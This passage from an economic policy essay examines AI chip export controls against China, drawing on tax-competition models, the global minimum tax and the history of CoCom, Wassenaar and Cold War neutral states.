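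Lancieri and his co-authors would call this arbitrage, in which customers take advantage of differences between existing rules. A contest also requires governments to loosen their rules, or refuse to tighten them, to win the business. Moonshot's search is good evidence of arbitrage but only weak evidence of a contest. Economists have studied the step from arbitrage to a contest much more closely for tax than for chips. A gain from ending a contest over chips is plausible where customers rent them remotely, but nobody has measured it.

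The same paper is also pessimistic about the remedy. Differences between national rules invite arbitrage, but each country that closes itself off to prevent it loses economies of scale. The paper expects this trade-off to produce clubs of states with similar interests rather than a worldwide regime, and expects states to insist on their independence in compute infrastructure. It also warns that companies may capture the process and get the common rule they wanted, in which case countries that had been competing to offer lax rules would formally agree on lax rules. In June 2026, 35 countries and regions issued a statement supporting "innovation-friendly" policy and more exports, which does little to ease that worry.

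### How far controls have slowed Chinese AI

Researchers can't observe what Chinese AI would look like without the controls, but they can measure how far it trails American AI and then ask how much of the gap is due to a shortage of chips.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind frontier closed models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The gap narrowed despite controls that some expected to widen it, although it might have narrowed sooner without them.

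ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an attempt by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to explain the gap. Top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even counting the compute Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.

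The 13-month estimate is for the whole compute gap, however, and the controls are only one reason for that gap. Chinese companies also spend less. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimated some time ago that controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese firms, and cited reports that these firms were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth roughly three months. If chips cost 60% more, the same budget buys less compute, by about two thirds of a doubling, which amounts to about two months of delay. This is probably too low, because it assumes that Chinese firms could get as many chips as they could pay for. But it suggests that the controls explain only part of the 13 months.

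Forecasters expect the November 2026 rules to have a larger effect. The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts think the gap, which had narrowed to as little as 3% in September, will probably widen in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives an estimate of up to nine months for the gap, compared with three to six earlier. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

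It will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from the chip rules, because American labs got better at blocking distillation at about the same time. Z.AI, another Chinese developer (also known as Zhipu), had planned to release its next flagship model in November and did not. One source partly blamed the safeguards against distillation, and a rule that took effect on 19 November can hardly have caused most of the delay. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distillation to slow updates to existing models first. Less compute would mainly affect pretraining, the large initial run that gives a new model its basic abilities. Some operators also have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue their existing services. The rule's effect should therefore become visible only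 during 2027.

Other researchers think controls mostly speed up substitution. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, argue that the controls often unintentionally strengthen China's self-reliance and research. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points to DeepSeek, which built its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800 and used efficient design to get more out of the chip. Nvidia had made the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American rules. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that a performance gap created by export controls lasts for long. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the control lists replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly.

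I would not put much weight on the number of suppliers, because a new supplier of cables raises it as much as a new supplier of advanced chips.

The efficiency argument has a similar weakness, because American labs can use the same techniques on far more chips. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China's refusal of the H200 also suggests that it would promote its own chips even if the United States sold freely. It is unclear how far those chips can replace American ones. The bank UBS expects domestic firms to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

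AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that restrictions on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed the growth of China's chip industry. It also finds that restrictions on the chips themselves have not prevented Chinese labs from building highly competitive models, though they have kept Chinese cloud companies from building much AI infrastructure abroad. The tool controls are the ones that the Netherlands and Japan joined. The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, so few other sellers remained. This difference in results is probably the best evidence that joint control works better than control by one state, but it is not conclusive, because a lithography machine is also much harder to smuggle or copy than a chip.

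### How much leaks away

China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Excluding it from the institute's figures raises the smuggled share from a fifth to a little over a quarter.

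Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each one sells. The detection rate is the weak point. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% possible.

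Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would not settle the third premise, because leakage is the share of a control's intended effect that is lost, and that share also depends on how much compute China would have had without the control. Suppose China has 100 units of compute and got 45 of them through smuggling and remote access, so the controls were meant to leave it with 55. If it would have had 300 units in a free market, the controls were meant to remove 245 and removed 200, so leakage is 18% and the policy mostly works. If it would have had only 120, they were meant to remove 65 and removed 20, so leakage is 69% and the policy mostly doesn't work, even though the amount of smuggling is the same.

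The two-producer example may also understate the value of closing the last leaks, because it gives every unit of strictness the same benefit. If each halving of compute delays a developer by about three months, then removing 50 of its 100 units delays it by three months, and removing 25 of the remaining 50 delays it by another three. Each chip withheld would then add a longer delay than the one before.

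Two cooperating governments could find some leaks fairly easily. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI, which found the mismatch, considers it consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysian and American officials could have noticed it much earlier if they had compared these records regularly. Chatham House argues more generally that when countries act alone, circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between their rules.

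### What controls cost the producers

The study by Crosignani and colleagues, first published in April 2024 and revised in February 2025, is the most careful estimate of what American firms lose from export controls. The US government lists foreign companies that need special scrutiny, and most American exports of sensitive goods to them require a licence. The researchers collected the dates when the government added Chinese companies to these lists and used a database of business relationships to find those companies' American suppliers. They then compared the suppliers' share prices with what movements in the wider market would predict, from 10 days before each announcement to 20 days after it. Their sample has 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers.

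The suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to that prediction, or $857 million per company, for a total loss of about $130 billion across the 156 companies. Bloomfield and Gordon give the Federal Reserve figure as more than $150 billion, but the lower number is from the revised study. Compared with similar firms that also exported to China, the suppliers' revenues fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods. Over the next three years, they did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries.

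These losses are real, but they don't measure the cost of controlling AI chips. The share-price sample covers suppliers of many kinds of goods and ends in 2022, the year the main chip controls began. A fall in market value also reflects all the future profits investors expect a firm to lose, so the $130 billion is not an annual loss. The damage may, however, extend beyond what the study measured. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, examined the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia and found that affected firms also exported less of other products and less to other countries.

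The evidence on research funding is mixed. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a total loss of the Chinese market for American chip companies and reasons that lower revenue would mean less research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines the controls the United States has actually imposed and reports no effect on innovation. Both could be right, since the actual controls left many sales to China in place. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital expenditure, but that measures spending on factories and equipment rather than research.

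Lost sales of AI chips may have cost little so far, because memory and packaging are in short supply and a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China usually goes to another customer. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run, but reply that companies decide on research years ahead, based on the size of the market they expect. To offset the loss, Bloomfield and Gordon propose tax credits for the affected industries.

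A joint rule would take Chinese customers away from Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms too, without bringing back the ones American firms had lost, so the producers' total losses would rise. The fourth premise then depends on how much a delay of a few months in Chinese AI is worth. The existing estimates don't settle this, because they measure lost sales in dollars and delay in months. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within two or three years may consider even two months worth well over $130 billion, while someone who expects slower change, or who doubts that a Chinese lead would do much damage, may think the delay isn't worth the lost sales, even before counting any harm to outsiders.

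## What tax coordination shows about agreements that leave states out

Economists have found conditions under which a tax agreement between some states also benefits the states outside it, sometimes more than the members. This research is relevant to chips because companies can move investment and profits to states with lower taxes, much as AI developers can rent chips in states with laxer checks. However, its most encouraging result depends on a condition that often holds for taxes but may not hold for chips.

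### Two models of tax competition

Tax competition arises when governments set their taxes separately while the things they tax can move across borders. Keen and Konrad's *The theory of international tax competition and coordination* organises its survey of the field around two standard models and distinguishes the movement of productive capital, such as factories, from the shifting of profits on paper.

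In the 1986 Zodrow–Mieszkowski–Wilson model, the world has a fixed stock of productive capital, which goes wherever it earns most after tax. If the last unit of capital in country i adds f′(kᵢ) to output and the government takes tᵢ in tax, investors earn f′(kᵢ) − tᵢ, and capital moves until that return is the same everywhere. A country that raises its tax therefore loses capital, which lowers its wages and leaves it less to tax. Other countries benefit from receiving the capital, but a government that cares only about its own citizens ignores this. As a result, governments generally set taxes too low and spend too little on public services.

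*Enhanced Cooperation in an Asymmetric Model of Tax Competition* (Vrijburg and de Mooij, 2009) simulated this model with three countries of equal size. Competition pushed tax rates about 20% below the best common rate when private consumption was a poor substitute for public services, and more than 50% below when the two were closer substitutes.

In Ravi Kanbur and Michael Keen's 1993 model, shoppers cross a border to pay less sales tax if they save more than the trip costs, and governments try to raise as much revenue as they can. If a country of one million people borders a country of ten million, a tax cut costs the small country some revenue from its own residents but attracts shoppers from a population ten times as large. The small country therefore undercuts the large one. The same reasoning applies to anything taxable that its owner can move at some cost, including company profits.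 *Limits to Competition* (Agrawal 2024) builds on the model to compare remedies.

A company choosing where to build a data centre is like the investor in the 1986 model. A Beijing developer that rents chips in Europe is more like the shopper in the other model, because it stays in Beijing and only its spending crosses the border.

### When a partial union helps everyone

In 1999, Kai Konrad and Guttorm Schjelderup studied what happens when two of three countries agree on their taxes and the third stays out. They concluded that all three are likely to gain if tax rates are strategic complements, meaning that when one country raises its rate, the others want to raise theirs too. If the others want to lower theirs, the rates are strategic substitutes.

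In an example with invented numbers, three identical states each have a tax base of 12 − 2 × (own rate) + (the sum of the other two rates), and each state's revenue is its rate times its base. If the other two states charge 6, a state's base is 24 minus twice its own rate, and it collects the most revenue by also charging 6. All three therefore charge 6, and each collects 72.

Now suppose two of the states unite and set one rate. When they raise it by 1, each loses 2 units of base from its own increase but regains 1 from its partner's. Because each loses less base than it would by raising its rate alone, they set a higher rate. If the outsider kept its rate at 6, the members would charge 9 and collect 81 each. But the outsider now has more to tax, so it raises its rate too. The members end up at 10 and the outsider at 8.

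| Arrangement | Each member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| No union | rate 6, revenue 72 (all three states) | none |
| Two states unite | rate 10, revenue 100 | rate 8, revenue 128 |
| All three unite at a rate of 10 | rate 10, revenue 120 | none |

Most of the members' gain comes from the outsider's response, which takes them from 81 to 100. The outsider gains even more because it benefits from the members' higher rates while still undercutting them. Larger models give similar results. In simulations by Peter Birch Sørensen, reported in *The Better Route to Global Tax Coordination* (Konrad and Thum 2018), the benefits were small for the coordinating countries and large for the bystanders.

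Han (2013), in *Who benefits from partial tax coordination?*, solves a version of the capital model in which a tax union of two countries raises each member's welfare by 41% and more than doubles the third country's. But all the capital belongs to investors from outside the three countries, and Han does not count their welfare. Han's equations imply that the investors lose about 9% more than the three countries gain, because the difference in tax rates draws half of all the capital into one country, where it is less productive. The result that everyone gains therefore applies only to the states, which gain at the expense of the investors who pay the tax.

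### Substitutes and differences in size

Vrijburg and de Mooij found that when a union raises its tax rate, a country outside it may cut its own rate instead of raising it too. Capital flows from the union to the outsider, whose revenue rises even if its rate stays the same. If its citizens then value extra public spending much less than before, the government may prefer to cut the rate. Vrijburg and de Mooij found this response more likely when the outsider is large, partly because a large country tends to own capital abroad and loses income when the union's tax lowers the worldwide return on capital.

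In the three-state example, an outsider that needed only 80 in revenue might cut its rate to 4. The members could then collect at most 64 each, by charging 8, which is less than the 72 they each collected without a union.

Differences in size also make unions harder to form. In Vrijburg and de Mooij's simulations, small countries seldom gain from joining a partial union, and all countries accept worldwide harmonisation only if they are similar in size. Agrawal, using the Kanbur–Keen approach, finds that two jurisdictions of unequal size will unite voluntarily only if their sizes are fairly close or one pays the other to join.

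Agrawal also finds that a coalition that chooses its own rate raises more total revenue than a minimum rate for everyone, and that a minimum rate raises more than full harmonisation. Full harmonisation raises the least, even though it covers the most states, because proposals for it usually choose a rate between the existing ones, which competition has already pushed down. In the three-state example every state starts at 6, so harmonising at the average would change nothing. A worldwide chip rule that averaged current national rules would have the same defect.

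### Why members would rather be outside

Economists use two tests, originally developed for price cartels, to judge whether a coalition is stable (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*). A coalition is internally stable if no member can do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider can do better by joining.

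The union of two is internally stable, because if either member left, the union would end and everyone would go back to collecting 72. Each member would still rather be the outsider, which collects 128. The union is also externally stable as long as the common rate stays at 10, because the outsider would collect only 120 if it joined.

The members would like the outsider to join, because revenue for each of them would rise from 100 to 120. They could pay it a little over 8 to make up for its loss. But then each member would have less than 120, and could collect 128 by leaving if the other two stayed together. Side payments alone can't keep all three in, because that would take 3 × 128 = 384 and they collect only 360 between them. A higher common rate would solve the problem in this example, because three states acting together keep a base of 12 each whatever they charge. At a rate of 11,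 each would collect 132 and none would want to leave. Real governments can't rely on this, since at some point higher taxes discourage investment everywhere.

Climate agreements have the same problem, because each state does best when the others cut emissions. Grabisch and colleagues report that in the standard models only two or three states typically join without extra incentives. They find that charging states to leave can produce larger stable coalitions. In the three-state example, an exit charge of more than 8 would keep all three together at a rate of 10.

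### A small coalition first, or everyone at once

Supporters of small coalitions often hope that others will join later. Konrad and Thum tested this with a model in which one state leads the negotiations and makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to two others. The leader knows exactly what one of them, here called the ally, will accept. The other is unpredictable, perhaps because it has a new government that dislikes signing agreements.

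If the leader could predict both, it would reach a worldwide agreement by either route. If it can't predict both, the route matters, as the three-state example shows. Compared with no union, a union of all three at a rate of 10 brings a total gain of 144. With a union of two, each member gains 28 and the outsider gains 56.

If the leader negotiates with both states at once, a refusal by the unpredictable state would lose the whole 144, so the leader makes it a generous offer. If the leader unites with the ally first, the pair secures a gain of 56, and the unpredictable state gains 56 by staying out. Only 32 of the 144 is left to win, so the leader has less to lose from a refusal and offers less. If the leader approaches the unpredictable state first, 88 is at stake, because it must later give the ally 56 of the 144 to join.

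The chance of success can depend heavily on the order of negotiation. Suppose the unpredictable state's dislike of signing is equally likely to take any value from −60 to 60 in the same units. In the model, a worldwide agreement then has an 85% chance if the leader negotiates with both states at once, 62% if it starts with the unpredictable state, and 38% if it leaves that state until last. Konrad and Thum add that the leader may sometimes prefer the route least likely to succeed, because it collects the gains from the ally early.

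These results rest on strong assumptions. In the model, a refusal in joint talks leaves everyone with nothing, whereas a real leader could still form a union with its ally. Joint talks would look less attractive if the model allowed for that. The results also depend on the outsider gaining from the partial union. If the outsider loses, starting with the unpredictable state makes a worldwide agreement more likely than joint talks do. Starting with the ally does so only if the outsider's loss exceeds the members' combined gain.

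### The global minimum tax

In October 2021, more than 135 countries and jurisdictions agreed that multinational companies with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. More than 60 countries had implemented this global minimum tax by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

The agreement works through a top-up tax. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays €5 million there and owes another €10 million to bring the rate up to 15%, leaving aside a deduction for payroll and physical assets. The low-tax country has the first claim to the €10 million, according to Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026). If it does not collect the money, the company's home country can, and if the home country does not, other countries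 where the company operates can.

A low-tax country that refuses to collect the top-up therefore saves the company nothing and gives the money to another government. In the three-state example, the outsider gains by charging less than the members. The top-up tax removes most of that advantage without the outsider's consent. By January 2026, 46 jurisdictions had introduced their own top-up taxes, including most jurisdictions with low or no corporate tax. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects its top-up tax to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term.

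The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that brokered the deal, first expected it to raise $150 billion a year worldwide, then increased the estimate to about $220 billion (*Revenue impact of international tax reform better than expected*, 2023). A year later it lowered the estimate to $155–192 billion, or 6.5% to 8.1% of all corporate tax revenue (OECD, 2024). It also predicted that companies would shift only half as much profit as before, which would shrink the tax base of investment hubs, where companies book large profits, by about 30%. The hubs should still gain revenue, because they can tax what remains at a higher rate. Tax Notes puts their gain at roughly 18.5% to 37%, proportionally more than for any other group of countries.

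Governments may lose some of this money by competing for companies. Janeba and Schjelderup (2023), in *The global minimum tax raises more revenues than you think*, point out that when companies shift less profit abroad, each becomes more valuable to the country where it operates, so governments will pay more to attract it. In their model, if governments compete through lump-sum subsidies, the higher subsidies exactly offset what high-tax countries gain from the minimum tax. Similarly, Han finds that if members of a tax union agree on a rate but still compete by building infrastructure, the union can leave both the members and the outsider worse off.

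#### The American exemption

The United States has been the agreement's largest problem. President Trump rejected the deal in January 2025, and Congress drafted a heavy tax on the American income of countries that applied one of the top-up rules to US companies. Congress dropped the threat that June, after France and Germany had conceded. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) describes the arrangement that followed, which the G7 agreed to in principle that month and 147 jurisdictions adopted in January 2026. Companies with a US parent no longer face the top-up tax that home countries collect or the one that other countries collect as a last resort. According to RSM, the United States was the only country that qualified for this exemption in January 2026.

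The justification is that the United States has its own minimum tax of 14%. But that tax is based on a company's average rate across its foreign profits, while the global minimum tax is calculated separately for each country. If an American company earns $100 million in a country with no tax and $100 million in a country that charges 28%, its average rate is 14% and it owes nothing more under the American tax. Under the global tax, it would owe up to $15 million on the untaxed profit.

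TaxWatch's *A blank cheque?* estimates that the exemption could free US companies from about $40.5 billion of top-up tax a year. This would be between a fifth and a quarter of the revenue the OECD had forecast, though the two estimates use different methods. The exemption does not cover the top-up taxes that low-tax countries collect themselves, so Ireland can still collect its top-up tax from American companies there. This is probably the main reason the agreement still has value. Zorka Milin, a campaigner for financial transparency quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, says the new arrangement both waters down the tax and preserves it.

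The minimum tax is closer to a multilateral agreement than Pax Silica is. It has detailed common rules, and Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) reports that members will review one another's laws for compliance. Even so, the United States, its most powerful participant, left and got the terms changed. Bruegel argues that EU countries had markets large enough to apply the original rules to American companies but gave way because they feared retaliation.

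### How far the comparison carries over to chips

A tax haven, a state that attracts profits by taxing them very little, does not need the coalition's help, because it can set a low tax rate and maintain a reliable legal system itself. But a state that wants to host AI data centres needs a steady supply of chips, which producer states can withhold. If outsiders in the three-state example collected less than 72 instead of 128, they would want to join without payment from the members.

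This difference also changes the lesson from Konrad and Thum. For hosts that would lose by being left out, a small coalition of producers may be a good first step towards a wider agreement, if it starts with the partner it is least sure of. Their warning still applies to a state that can make its own chips or buy them from a supplier outside the coalition. That state may do better outside, because each member that joins before it leaves it more business to win.

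Konrad and Schjelderup's result is harder to apply to AI chips, because taxes raise money for the state that sets them, while checks on customers usually don't. When members raise their taxes, the outsider raises its own rate because it can now collect more. When members tighten their checks on who rents chips, the customers they turn away go to the outsider, which can charge them higher rents. The tax models include no reason for the outsider to check these customers more carefully. It might do so if it feared attacks from them, or if the coalition credibly threatened to cut off its chip supply. Members therefore can't safely assume that outsiders will tighten their rules too.

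The tax models also leave out the people who pay the tax. In Han's version these are foreign investors, whom no government in the model represents. Chip controls restrict buyers that include states and their companies, which can retaliate, pay for smuggling or develop their own chips. The earlier example of two producers is closer to this case than the three-state example because it counted the outsider's losses.

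Gaps in coverage may also do less harm in a tax agreement than in one on AI chips. If a tax agreement covers countries with 80% of the profits, governments can still collect a large part of the revenue, and one that loses out one year can recover the money later or accept compensation. An agreement that covers 80% of the world's data centres may achieve much less, because a developer refused by most hosts needs only one with enough chips. If that developer then trains a model for cyberattacks, a later payment won't undo the damage. The size of the gap matters, since a host with a few thousand chips can't replace one with a few hundred thousand.

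Such harm can reach everyone, so outsiders also benefit when members prevent it. This gives states a reason to leave the work to others, and in this respect chip controls resemble climate agreements more than tax agreements. The tendency towards small coalitions that Grabisch and colleagues describe is therefore relevant to chips, especially for states that have another supplier and can't easily be excluded.

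The top-up tax is probably the most useful idea to borrow. If one state does not apply the rule, another can. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access already does something like this, because it applies whatever the host's own law says. But it lacks the incentive that won over the tax havens, which is that a low-tax country keeps the money if it collects the top-up itself. A host that screens its customers bears the cost and may lose some of them. A chip agreement could create a similar incentive by giving hosts that carry out the checks themselves faster or more certain access to chips.

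Such an agreement would also have to cope with American power. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, argues that the United States and China could block such taxes if small countries introduced them alone, and that a regional coalition would be harder to stop. It cites the European Union, which passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. The minimum tax is a less encouraging precedent, because the European Union was part of that coalition and still accepted an exemption for American companies.

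The United States has even more leverage over chips than it had over tax, since American firms design most of them. If it demanded an exemption for its own companies, host countries could still inspect American data centres on their territory, just as Ireland can still tax American companies' profits there. But they could not stop the United States from selling chips to a buyer the other members had agreed to refuse.

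## What export control regimes since CoCom have achieved

No later export control regime has achieved as much as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western governments limited exports to the Soviet bloc and China from 1950 to 1994. CoCom lasted that long even though American demands for tighter controls often annoyed the other members, and several neutral states ended up following much of its embargo.

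### How CoCom worked

CoCom began with seven members and ended with 17: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that CoCom had ever had a written founding agreement. Members followed rules they had all agreed to, though they had no legal duty to do so.

CoCom's members kept three lists: weapons, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which had three grades of control. Members needed special permission to sell some goods, could sell others up to a quota, and could sell the rest freely as long as they monitored how buyers used them. The number of items that needed special permission rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. By July 1958 the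 members had cut it to 118.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it took the case to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could veto it. Vetoes were rare. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, with the United States objecting in 30 of the 31. The United States also submitted about half of all requests in the 1970s, partly because many were for computers that only American firms made.

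Each CoCom member enforced the rules through its own licences, customs officers and courts. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a 1987 review by an American expert panel, found that some members took enforcement much more seriously than others. The panel considered sales to Western countries outside CoCom the weakest part of the system, because few members checked what buyers there did with the goods.

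The panel also criticised the rule that removing an item from the list, like adding one, required unanimous consent. One member could therefore keep the rest officially committed to a control that most considered pointless. The panel feared that members would enforce such controls carelessly, and proposed making removal easier while keeping unanimity for additions.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

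CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, and its members kept their control lists until a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members maintain common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and tell one another about some of the licences they refuse. Each government must require a licence for listed items but is free to grant it, and no other member can veto the sale.

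Changes to Wassenaar's control lists need consensus, so any member can block them. Russia has blocked many new entries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It has an obvious reason to do so, because these entries would help Western states restrict its supply of advanced technology, much of which they have already cut off. Blocking new entries is worse for AI controls than the usual holdout in CoCom, where the United States wanted to keep old items on the list, because the newest chips and tools matter most for AI.

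Some members have written the controls that Russia blocked into their national rules. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and certain chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This preserves a common list, but each government chooses its own wording and dates.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names Wassenaar as one of the models for a system that could halt dangerous AI training runs worldwide. Wassenaar seems a poor model for this, since its members can license whatever exports they like.

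### Did CoCom slow the Soviet Union?

No one has a reliable estimate of how many years CoCom set the Soviet Union back, because Soviet industry would have lagged in any case. In 1985, for example, Americans made 37 billion long-distance calls between cities and Soviet citizens made 1.7 billion, according to Jensen-Eriksen (2019) in *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*. Most of that gap must have had causes other than the embargo, because CoCom's European members did not agree to restrict telecommunications exports until 1984.

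Soviet spying is better evidence that the embargo had some effect. A double agent code-named Farewell gave French intelligence a list of the Western technology the Soviet Union wanted for 1979 to 1981, with the roubles set aside for each target. The Soviet Union would hardly have paid spies to get things it could simply buy. But American officials used the same material to argue that a lot of technology was getting past the embargo. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) quotes Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, telling Congress in 1983 that every new Soviet weapons system American officials saw relied at least partly on Western technology. The 1987 panel judged the embargo "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect".

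The cost to exporters is a little clearer. A consultant working for the panel estimated that export controls cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. Wallerstein and Snyder report that the United States exported about $62 billion of dual-use manufactures under licence that year, roughly 40% of its manufactured exports. The estimated cost was therefore equal to about 6% of all US manufactured exports.

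That estimate includes sales lost in friendly countries. The United States claimed control over US goods even after their sale abroad, so a French company needed American permission to resell a machine with controlled US parts. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, which describe visits to Europe and Asia in 1986, found that many European companies were trying to design American parts out of their products. Once a company had switched to a Japanese supplier, American firms struggled to win it back.

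### Toshiba–Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known leak came from companies in two member states. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines whose nine axes of movement made them suitable for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers, and the machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine had described them to the Japanese authorities as a simpler model that CoCom did not restrict.

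American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, so that its submarines were harder to track. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

In December 1985 a former employee of a Japanese trading company that had worked on the deal wrote to CoCom in Paris about the sale, which neither government had discovered. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and they pursued the case seriously only after the United States pressed them with more evidence. Newspapers first reported the sale in March 1987.

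A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine and gave two of its employees suspended sentences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and a 1988 trade law imposed sanctions on the companies involved. Two months before the story broke, the 1987 panel had recommended looser controls on trade among Western countries. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the affair ended serious consideration of them under President Reagan. Japan strengthened its enforcement, and the results impressed an American delegation that visited in 1990.

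In the Toshiba case, CoCom relied on one government's export paperwork and learned of the illegal sale only through one man's letter. False paperwork would work just as well for a shipment of AI chips. But chips are easier to check after delivery, because the host state's government can send someone to count them in a data centre, while American inspectors could not visit the Leningrad shipyard.

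### How the neutral states came to cooperate

Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom, bought technology from its members and traded with the Soviet bloc. They are the closest precedent for states that host data centres but have no say in chip export rules.

The United States first put pressure on Europe's neutral countries around 1950. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how Sweden promised not to re-export Western strategic goods, but the United States also wanted limits on exports of Swedish products and delayed sales of strategic materials until Sweden agreed in June 1951. Switzerland offered to hold its strategic exports to the East at their 1949–50 level. The United States blocked Swiss purchases until the Swiss accepted a lower limit in an oral agreement that July. Austria, which Soviet and Western troops still occupied, and Finland, on the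 Soviet border, had less freedom to cooperate openly. In Vienna and Helsinki, American committees monitored US shipments with quiet help from local officials.

Neutral countries still gained from staying outside CoCom. During the Korean War they supplied about half of all the goods that non-communist countries sold to communist Europe. They resembled the outsider in the earlier tax example, which did best by charging less than the members, but the United States could take away something they needed more than this trade.

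American pressure on neutral countries returned after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. An influential report for the US Department of Defense had already recommended selling neutral countries only what the United States was willing to sell to the Soviet Union. In 1984 American officials warned Austria that it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless it tightened its controls on re-exports. A Swedish government agency concluded that an American embargo would return Sweden to the age of the horse and carriage.

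In 1985 Congress added Section 5(k) to the Export Administration Act, under which a country that introduced controls comparable to CoCom's could receive the same treatment as a member. Its companies would get American technology quickly, without an individual licence for each purchase. Officials called this "Gold Card" status.

Switzerland was the first to get Gold Card status. According to a second set of *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1991), it checked its own exports and gave foreign governments copies of Swiss licences when a sale contained their goods. Austria eventually agreed to tighten its controls. A Swedish defence agency monitored whether Swedish companies complied "voluntarily", and American officials accepted only licence applications that the agency had approved. Even so, Finland received Gold Card status before Sweden did, and the Swedes complained.

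Rauma-Repola, a Finnish company, agreed in 1985 to build two deep-sea submersibles for the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It had told the CIA about the project from the start and heard no objection, apparently because the Americans doubted that its cheap steel design would work. In February 1986 the United States began to fear that the vessels could cut Western cables or remove the sensors that tracked Soviet submarines, and it froze export licences for the whole of Finland.

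Finland and the United States settled the matter in June 1987 with an exchange of letters. Finland preferred this to a treaty because it could still call itself neutral. Rauma-Repola delivered the two submersibles late and with reduced performance, and accepted no further orders for them. The Confederation of Finnish Industries agreed to screen exports and alert the US embassy to sensitive ones. In return, Finland could buy American technology almost as easily as a CoCom member could.

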